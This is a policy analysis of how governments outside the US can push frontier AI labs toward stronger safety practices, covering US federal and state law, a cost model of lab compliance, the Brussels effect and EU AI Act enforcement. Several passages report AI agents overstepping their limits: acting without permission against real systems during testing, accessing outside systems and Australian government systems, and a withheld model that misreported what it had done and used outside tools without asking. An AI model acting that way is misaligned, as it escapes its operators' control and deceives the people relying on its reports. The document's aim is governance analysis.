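# How Governments Outside the Host Country Can Influence the Safety Practices of Frontier AI Labs

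## Frontier labs, their host governments and the governments outside

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a handful exist, and most have their headquarters in the United States, but people use their models almost everywhere. A dangerous ability that a lab fails to contain can therefore do harm in countries whose governments had no say in how the lab built or tested the model. Such a government may want the lab to publish more about its models, or to hold one back until outsiders have tested it. Whether it can get the lab to do so depends first on who has authority over the lab and how much of that authority the host government uses.

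The matter became more pressing in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during testing. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

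### The labs and their hosts

Newsday gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples of US-based frontier labs. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google's frontier models are the work of its subsidiary Google DeepMind. By most counts, the group also includes Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* reports that the chiefs of Meta and SpaceX joined the other three companies at a White House meeting in September 2026.

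A lab's host country is the country whose government has direct legal power over its headquarters and main development work. For all five companies, that is the United States. Google DeepMind is a slightly less clear case because its head office is in London, where British law applies to its staff, but its owner is in California. Every other government is an outside government, as is the European Union when it acts as a bloc.

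Schwab and colleagues use the term "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but still matters because of its market, regional influence or rule-making. Earlier writers had kept the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues widened it, partly because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for developers. A jurisdiction counts as a host only if a company headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold they take from Californian law. France and Canada come closest. Mistral AI and Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates of their computing suggest that neither had crossed the threshold by 30 July 2026. Schwab and colleagues write that each middle power "must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it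 cannot license or tax". This fairly describes who controls development, but it slightly overstates the limits on taxation, since several countries tax the local revenue of large digital firms, including Google.

China is the other main host, and its government does regulate AI. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have generally had to undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Those rules are largely about content, and a foreign government may well think they do too little about other dangers. But Chinese labs already have to follow binding orders from their government, and outsiders have little prospect of adding to them. The idea that foreign pressure might make up for missing domestic rules is relevant mainly to US labs.

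### The federal record

In early December 2026 the United States had no binding federal law on frontier AI safety. For a time the administration focused mainly on stopping the states from making their own. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also put some federal broadband money at risk for states with laws the administration judged onerous. The state laws remained in place, because only Congress or the courts, not an executive order, can displace a state statute.

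The administration's tone changed in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with stronger cyber capabilities than any before it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. On 5 May, according to EY, the administration announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, had signed voluntary agreements with several developers for access to their models before release. Trump was due to sign a presidential order on 21 May with executives present, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the draft. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He later signed a version without a ceremony, Newsday reported.

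That version is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to build classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. All of this is voluntary, and under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

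The order's classified tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside them. Section 3(c) limits only how officials may read this one section, so it does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or a president from signing a different order. Participation is voluntary, and *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, finds no penalty for a lab that stays out. But it warns that such a lab may do worse in the competition for government contracts and for early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

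The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also asked whether the framework prevents a lab from sharing its models with outside governments, a question that matters a good deal to them.

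On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a further voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), a separate order signed the same day made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI. Foreign officials who search later US documents only for "AI" will miss some of them.

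### Bills in Congress

Congress had drafted AI legislation but enacted none. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors. It would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These developers would also have to undergo independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the government could restrict a model in an emergency, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer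 could ask for a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify its order. In September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill would impose these duties in exchange for limits on state regulation. An early draft from June would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call quoted safety groups that liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it because of the block. The sponsors then narrowed the block, but the July text would still bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. That clause could matter to foreign officials who rely on California to make developers disclose information.

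A second proposal takes the opposite position on state regulation. On 19 November Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, before the bill text existed. The act would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

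If a bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats according to Mesa (2026), *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. They can set the agenda and hold hearings, but most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds of each chamber (67 senators and 290 representatives, if all vote) needed to override a veto. Both proposals have Republican sponsors, which helps. But Trump remains president until January 2029, and in September his vice president was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) noted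 in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. A binding federal law is possible in 2027, but an outside government would be unwise to plan around one.

### Why "declines to regulate" is only partly true

The United States has no federal statute regulating frontier AI, but some states do regulate it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models above the 10²⁶ line, with heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. All frontier developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The large ones must also send that office summaries of their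 assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, which is a lab's use of a model inside the company, before or without any public release. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison with the EU's rules which found that SB 53 has no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, it resembles California's law but has a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed a frontier safety bill in the spring of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of these measures is strict. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had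 failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does had become law. The state laws therefore mostly make existing practices mandatory, which still has some value because labs cannot quietly drop a practice that the law requires.

The US government does intervene when a particular model or company alarms it, as in June 2026, when it placed export controls on Anthropic's models. This intervention and the unpublished testing framework suggest that it acts through negotiation and one-off decisions, with few general rules that outsiders can read. This is arguably harder for a foreign government to deal with than either strict regulation or none, because the foreign government cannot tell in advance what the US will tolerate, and the lab may not know either.

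### What outsiders can ask for, and with what

Leverage here means the ability to make a lab do something it would not otherwise do, by changing what it gains or loses. If a ministry demands test results that a lab had already decided to publish, the ministry has no leverage under this definition, even if it claims credit for the publication.

The lab's response also matters. Safety practices, the steps a lab takes to limit harm, fall into four levels that differ greatly in how much they cost the company.

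1. Publishing information. A lab puts out its safety framework, as California now requires.
2. Admitting outside testers. The agreements of May 2026 that gave CAISI access to models before release are an example.
3. Adding safeguards to released models. A lab trains its model to refuse requests for sexual images of children, or puts a filter in front of it.
4. Changing or delaying development. A lab stops a training run because a test has turned up a dangerous capability, and does not resume until it has a remedy.

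Success at the first two levels can leave the model unchanged. A lab might publish a long document and give three teams of testers access without altering anything a user or an attacker would notice. A government that reports success at the first level may have achieved something useful, but it should not present this as success at the fourth.

An outside government lacks the powers to reach the fourth level directly. It cannot send inspectors into an office in San Francisco, halt a training run in an American data centre or compel the engineers there to testify. Often it will not know that the run is happening. Internal deployment is especially hard to reach because nobody abroad has bought anything yet, so a foreign regulator has no transaction to regulate.

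A government outside the host country may still have something the lab wants or needs. The most obvious example is customers. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on the providers of general-purpose models, with substantial penalties. A country's courts can hear claims over harm done on its territory. A few countries host suppliers the labs depend on, such as the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, ASML, or the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. Expertise also helps. Levi and colleagues judge that the UK institute's testing of models before release, though voluntary, gives the British government a more settled role than the US framework gives the US government. Labs also employ people abroad, who are subject to local law. These assets are very unevenly spread, with the customers in the EU and the testers and DeepMind staff in Britain, while most countries have courts and a modest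 number of subscribers.

Some analysts doubt that outside governments can do much to influence frontier labs. Anton Leicht argues that using middle-power regulation to constrain frontier development was always marginal and has become counterproductive, because enforcement against US developers is politically fragile and Washington treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks these states should concentrate on how AI is used within their borders. Schwab and colleagues reply that the published record can't yet settle the point, since it mostly lists countries' laws without showing what those laws require of whom. Their own count gives Leicht some support, since few of the provisions they found are binding. But a count of laws can't show whether a lab changed its conduct, which requires examining particular attempts to influence labs and what the lab stood to lose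 in each.

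## Estimating how far a lab will give way

A lab that receives a demand from an outside government has three choices. It can comply, at a cost C. It can leave the country and lose V, the value of that market. Or it can stay and break the rule, with a probability p of paying a fine F and a probability b that the government excludes it from the market, in which case it loses V after all. A lab that cared only about money would comply when

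C < min(V, pF + bV)

A lab will comply only if complying costs less than both leaving and the expected cost of breaking the rule. An official can make this comparison for each of the four levels of safety practice, from publishing information up to delaying development. The cost of complying, C, usually rises from one level to the next, and the level at which it exceeds the lower of the other two costs is a rough estimate of how far the lab will go.

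### Putting values on the terms

C includes only the costs that the demand adds. If California already requires a lab to publish a report, sending a copy to a foreign ministry costs almost nothing. For more serious demands, most of C is the revenue the lab loses while a product is delayed or works less well, and salaries and computing are a small part.

V is what the lab earns in the country minus the costs it would save by leaving, such as the computing that serves customers there. Training costs the same whether or not the lab leaves one country, so the lab loses more by leaving than its overall profit margin would suggest. A lab that is short of computing loses less, because it can use the capacity it frees by leaving to serve customers elsewhere. A small market may be worth very little to such a lab until more data centres open. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI temporarily stopped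 taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

F is the fine the lab expects, which is often well below the legal maximum. The probability p is the product of the chances that the regulator notices the breach, that it decides to act, and that the fine survives in court. If each of these is 60%, p is about 22%. For internal deployment, the chance that the regulator notices a breach may be close to zero.

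The probability of exclusion, b, depends mostly on whether the lab believes the government would exclude it. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers need AI close to the best available because their companies' competitors and the attackers targeting their networks will have it. A government that bans a leading model therefore harms its own users, and the lab knows this. Leicht recommends contracts with several foreign suppliers as protection against being cut off. These contracts would also make a threat of exclusion more believable, since the country could replace the lab it had banned.

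V, the value of the market to the lab, limits how much a government can demand. Suppose a market is worth $100 million a year to a lab and the expected fines for not complying are $150 million. If complying costs $120 million, the lab will leave, because leaving costs it only $100 million. Raising the fine can't change that. Small countries reach this limit quickly.

### A worked example

Anthropic's growth shows how fast these values can change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At an annual rate, these figures are $68 billion and $5.6 billion. The EU AI Act's main ceiling on fines for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of annual revenue, which would rise from about $0.17 billion to about $2 billion at these rates. But the Act uses revenue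 from the preceding financial year, so the cap on a fine imposed in late 2026 would be based on 2025 revenue and be much closer to the smaller figure.

The other inputs are assumptions. The outside government's market supplies 20% of Anthropic's revenue, roughly the share a bloc the size of the EU might supply. The margin on that revenue is 40%. This is higher than the 15% adjusted operating margin Nolan gives, because Nolan's figure subtracts costs, such as training, that Anthropic would still have if it left the market. Anthropic puts the chance of the maximum fine at 25% and the chance of exclusion within a year at 5%.

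| $ billion | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | 1.4 | 17 |
| Annualised revenue | 5.6 | 68 |
| Maximum fine at 3% (F) | 0.17 | 2.04 |
| Yearly value of the market (V) | 0.45 | 5.44 |
| Expected cost of breaking the rule (pF + bV) | 0.06 | 0.78 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic would have accepted a demand costing up to about $64 million in 2025 and up to about $780 million in 2026.

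The costs of meeting three possible demands are again assumptions. A detailed public report might cost $5 million in staff time and legal review. Letting an outside team test a model might cost $30 million, including engineers, computing and a few days' wait. A three-month delay would cost much more. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If holding back a new model worldwide cost the company half of such an increase, it would lose $2.7 billion in revenue, or about $1.1 billion in profit at a 40% margin.

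Anthropic would readily agree to the report and the test, and would have agreed to both in 2025 too. It would refuse the worldwide delay. If it could satisfy the government by delaying the model only in that market, the cost would drop to about $220 million and it would comply.

Anthropic's growth therefore matters less at the two ends of the scale than the twelvefold rise in the last row suggests. Reports and tests were already cheap enough, and the cost of a delay grows with revenue. The growth matters most for demands in between, such as better safeguards during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) puts the safety monitoring OpenAI added in August at about 20% more computing during development. For every $1 billion a lab spends on that computing, monitoring would add $200 million, far more than the 2025 column allows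 but well within the 2026 one.

The result depends more on the guess about exclusion than on the guess about margin. Assuming a margin of 15% instead of 40% lowers the 2026 threshold only from $780 million to about $610 million. Assuming a 20% chance of exclusion instead of 5% raises the threshold to $1.6 billion, and even the worldwide delay becomes worth accepting. A government that can credibly threaten exclusion therefore gains more from doing so than from modestly raising its fines, though few governments can, for the reasons Leicht gives.

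### What the formula leaves out

A lab may accept costs that no regulator has imposed in order to protect its reputation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that shifting focus towards safety would be costly but worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Customers and employees both respond to a lab's reputation. An outside government can use this by publishing its testers' findings, if the terms of access allow.

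A lab will be less willing to agree to a government's demand if it worries about setting a precedent. If it expects five other countries to copy the demand, it will consider the burden of complying with all six before it agrees to the first. An official can reduce this worry by asking for something the lab already produces for another regulator, in the same format, though the request then achieves less.

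Competition also raises C. *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI post of 30 November 2026, called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's argument that a lab which holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound, and prices give it some support. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which may reflect customers' ability to switch to competitors. A rule that binds every lab in a market should cost each of them less than the same rule aimed at one.

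The host country can also change these values. The US government might threaten tariffs against a country that fines an American lab, which lowers p and b, or punish the lab for complying, which raises C. Both effects are hard to quantify. Because so much is unknown, the formula is more useful for ranking demands by how likely they are to succeed than for predicting the exact dollar figure at which a lab will refuse.

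### When a local rule spreads

The example treated a worldwide delay and a local one as different demands, and the distinction matters for most of what an outside government might want. A rule that changes a lab's conduct everywhere achieves more than one that changes it only for local customers. Companies often follow EU rules worldwide because keeping separate versions of a product costs more. This is the best-known example of a rule spreading beyond its jurisdiction, and Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named it the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. She distinguishes it from cases where other governments copy the EU's law.

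Bradford sets out five conditions. The market must be large enough that companies won't abandon it. The regulator must have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. It must want strict rules, since companies already following a stricter standard elsewhere have nothing to change. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move abroad, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, the company's product or conduct must be hard to divide between markets, for legal, technical or economic reasons, so that one standard is cheaper than two.

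Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the AI Act was still a draft. They expected parts of the Act to spread in both ways. They thought the companies most likely to choose to apply the rules outside the EU were large US technology firms selling systems that the draft classed as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. In their analysis, much depended on how early in production a company would have to separate the European and non-European versions. A second version is expensive if the company has to collect different data and train another system, because it pays for most of the work twice, but cheap if the company only has to add a notice or an extra check at the end.

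A lab that has decided to comply will extend the change worldwide if that costs less than running a separate version. In the Anthropic example, extending the three-month delay to the rest of the world would cost roughly another $860 million. Releasing the model on different dates in different countries costs very little, so the delay would stay local.

One objection to relying on the effect is that companies can withhold a product, which Bradford's first condition treats as too costly for them. In 2024 Meta said it would keep its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, out of the EU because of regulatory uncertainty there. Leicht writes that the size of the European economy long compelled technology companies to accept considerable costs, but that this "has lately started failing". He mentions this in passing and gives no cases, so it is better read as a well-informed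 impression than a finding. A second objection is that a lab's uniform global policy may not result from EU rules at all. Where Californian and European law require similar documents, a lab would probably publish a single document worldwide even if the EU repealed its rules.

None of this shows that the effect has ended. Whether a rule spreads depends heavily on which safety practice it concerns.

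### Practices a lab can split by country

An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's answers before the user sees them. A lab can switch it on for accounts in one country and leave it off everywhere else. Labs can also vary age checks, release dates, individual product features and some safeguards against serious misuse by country. Lü (2026) reports in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026, it limited high-risk requests about cyberattacks and passed some tasks to other models. A lab could apply that arrangement in only one country.

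A filter applied in only one country protects people there from what they might see or do with a model, but it does much less to stop attackers, who can work from a country without the filter or hide their location. Local compliance may therefore be close to worthless to an official worried about cyberattacks or pathogens, who needs the lab to change its practice worldwide.

Security of model weights, at the other extreme, is very hard to vary by country. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals a full copy can run the model without the lab's controls. Guarding the copy in a Frankfurt data centre more closely than the one in Texas gains little, because a thief will take whichever is easier to steal. Controls on research are equally hard to divide, since it would make no sense to apply them only on behalf of one country's users. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls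 Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes how OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and continuous monitoring in its research environments after one of its models accessed outside systems during testing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools.

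The cost of limiting a training change to one country depends on the stage of training. Removing dangerous material from the data before the main training run affects every later version of the model, and a second run without the change would be extremely expensive. But labs end with a shorter round of training that shapes what the model refuses to do, and repeating that round for a particular customer or country costs much less. An official who asks for "safer training" should say which stage they mean.

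The official has to choose between requesting a practice the lab can adopt in one country alone and requesting one it would have to adopt everywhere. The lab will concede the first kind more easily, so even a medium-sized country may succeed, but the change stops at the border. For the second kind, the lab compares the cost of changing its conduct everywhere with the value of one market. It will refuse more often, but if it agrees, everyone benefits. Countries with small markets will seldom win such global changes unless they act together or have leverage other than access to their customers.

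### Deciding whether a tool worked

Labs change their safety practices often and for many reasons, but a government that has just made a demand is tempted to take credit for any change that follows. These five tests help judge whether the demand caused the change.

1. Timing. The change should come after the demand and close to a date that mattered, such as a deadline or a hearing. If the lab announced its plan before the government acted, the claim fails. Close timing alone is weak evidence, because many things happen in AI in any given month.
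2. The company's own wording. A lab that names a law or a regulator as its reason has made the government's case for it. Silence is harder to interpret, since companies like to present a forced change as voluntary.
3. Geographic scope. A change that applies only in the country that asked for it almost certainly has a local cause. A worldwide change may still be the government's doing if the practice is hard to split, but then it needs other evidence.
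4. Rival causes. The official should list everything else that could have produced the change, including accidents, lawsuits, staff pressure, a shortage of computing and the host government, and ask whether the change would have happened without the demand.
5. What the company gave up. A lab that lost revenue, time or an ability its rivals kept has probably responded to some kind of pressure. A lab that published a description of its existing practice has given up very little.

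On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had regressed in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it would push ahead without asking permission, at times trying to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay. Either way, the decision is an example of a change at the fourth level.

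The timing fits events inside the company and in Washington better than anything an outside government did. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's growing concern to a July security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. SecurityWeek reported a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the company's largest planned run. Beaumont adds that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in the week before the announcement, and that its president was due at the White House the day after. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August, which is close enough to be worth checking, but no deadline fell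 in late September.

OpenAI's wording also suggests that foreign governments had little direct influence on the September decision. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", meaning the company's own, and press accounts of the announcement quote no one at OpenAI naming a foreign government or law. In May 2026, however, OpenAI (2026) presented its Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* distinguishes these legal duties from the company's older Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond the law. It is therefore reasonable to think the EU influenced the May document, but there is much less reason to think it influenced the September decision. It could have done so indirectly, since a lab that has told regulators in writing how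 it manages risk may find it harder to ignore a failed test, but nothing in OpenAI's public statements confirms that this happened.

Geographic scope doesn't help much. OpenAI withheld the model everywhere, as one would expect if the problem was the model's behavior. A purely European objection would more likely have led OpenAI to release the model later in Europe than elsewhere.

The decision has many other possible causes. Siddiqui mentions warnings from former researchers, resignations, and heavy demand for computing from an earlier Astra model. Siddiqui also reports that Altman had told staff at a meeting about the idea of a joint pause with rival labs. By 10 September, OpenAI had publicly supported slowing development if necessary. It may also have had a commercial motive, because businesses will hesitate to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Pressure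 from an outside government, Australia, is another possible cause. Lü lists unauthorised access to Australian government systems among OpenAI's recent incidents, so Australia had reason to complain. To claim credit, it would need to show that it asked for something and that the request affected the decision.

OpenAI's loss was real but limited. It lost an October launch, and Lü notes that Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on the same day as the announcement. But Zeff reported that OpenAI would turn to future models, which it expected to be even more capable, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI therefore lost perhaps a month or two of sales from a better model, plus whatever the pauses in training cost.

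On the public evidence, OpenAI's own tests explain its decision. The summer's incidents and the mood in Washington likely contributed, but no outside government can take credit for the decision. A dated request from a foreign regulator about Astra's behaviour, or an internal message citing one, would be grounds for revising that judgement. The formula would have predicted a release in October, because the threat of foreign fines or exclusion over this model was close to zero, but OpenAI held the model back because of concerns the formula omits, above all its reputation and its customers' trust.

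## Setting safety conditions for access to the European market

The European Union has gone further than any other outside government in using market access to influence frontier labs. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models supplied in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. Those duties began to apply in August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

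Under the Act, a lab can release a model without prior approval. The lab assesses the risks itself, decides whether they are acceptable and reports its findings to the European Commission. The Commission can then request more information, test the model or restrict it. How well this works depends largely on how candid the lab's assessment is and whether the Commission has staff with the time and skill to challenge it.

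### How a lab comes under the Act

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not it has an office there. "Placing on the market" means supplying the model in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity. Users don't have to pay, so a free chatbot counts. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that the law firm Osborne Clarke marked up to show the July 2026 amendments.

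Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, a lab places a model on the market if, for example, it offers the model to Europeans through a website, an app, a cloud service or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model), or makes it available for download there. A lab can also come under the Act through someone else's product. If a company in Texas builds a tool on a lab's model and sells the tool in Spain, the lab must meet the Act's duties unless it had clearly and unequivocally ruled out use in the EU, in which case the Texan company must meet them. The guidelines also cover some models that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service it provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. How far this applies to a lab's own research is disputed, because the Act exempts research, testing and development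 before a model reaches the market.

The guidelines don't bind the courts. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a lab that ignores them is taking a risk.

A lab from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before supplying a model there. The representative keeps the lab's technical documents for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If the representative has reason to think the lab is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

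### The threshold and the duties

The Act gives labs some duties for every general-purpose model and more for a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in the second category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The 2026 amendments did not change that figure. A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, which may be well before training ends.

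The lab can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still presents the risk that the safeguards are there to control. The Commission can also put a model that used less computing power in the category if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

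Article 53 requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model presents systemic risk.

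Article 55 adds safety duties for models with systemic risk. The lab must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware that runs it against cyberattack.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers over labs are in four articles, two of which cover information and testing. Article 91 lets it demand documents and any further information it needs to judge whether a lab is complying. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

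The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, specifies how much access this can involve. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including more access than the lab gives its own employees. It can also require the lab to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing.

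Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a lab comply with its duties, add safeguards after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the lab refuses, the Commission can fine it under *Article 101* up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a lab for refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information. Alternatively, a lab can offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

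Before fining a lab, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages. If fined, the lab can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the EU market, based on an initial finding that the lab has broken the rules. This is the closest thing the EU has to a stop order. But the power appears in the implementing regulation, not in the four articles, so a lab might well argue in court that the Commission had exceeded what the Act allows.

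*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The AI Act only weakly supports this claim, since Article 92 doesn't mention unreleased models and the exemption for development suggests otherwise. The Commission's restrictions also apply only within the EU, so it can't withdraw a model from customers in the United States.

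Two smaller changes came with enforcement. Companies that build on a lab's model can now report suspected breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies are well placed to notice missing documentation, but not to judge a lab's security. The July amendments also widened the AI Office's supervision of certain products built on general-purpose models, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

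### What the Code of Practice asks of a lab

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, details how developers can meet the duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the Code. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was one of the chairs, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 study of the Brussels effect in AI, was one of the vice-chairs. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof.

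The first commitment is to write a safety framework. For each main risk, the lab defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached, and state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead. The lab reviews the framework at least once a year and records what it changed and why.

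The lab must always assess four risks, and look for others: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It then tests the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, estimates how likely and severe each harm is, and adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.

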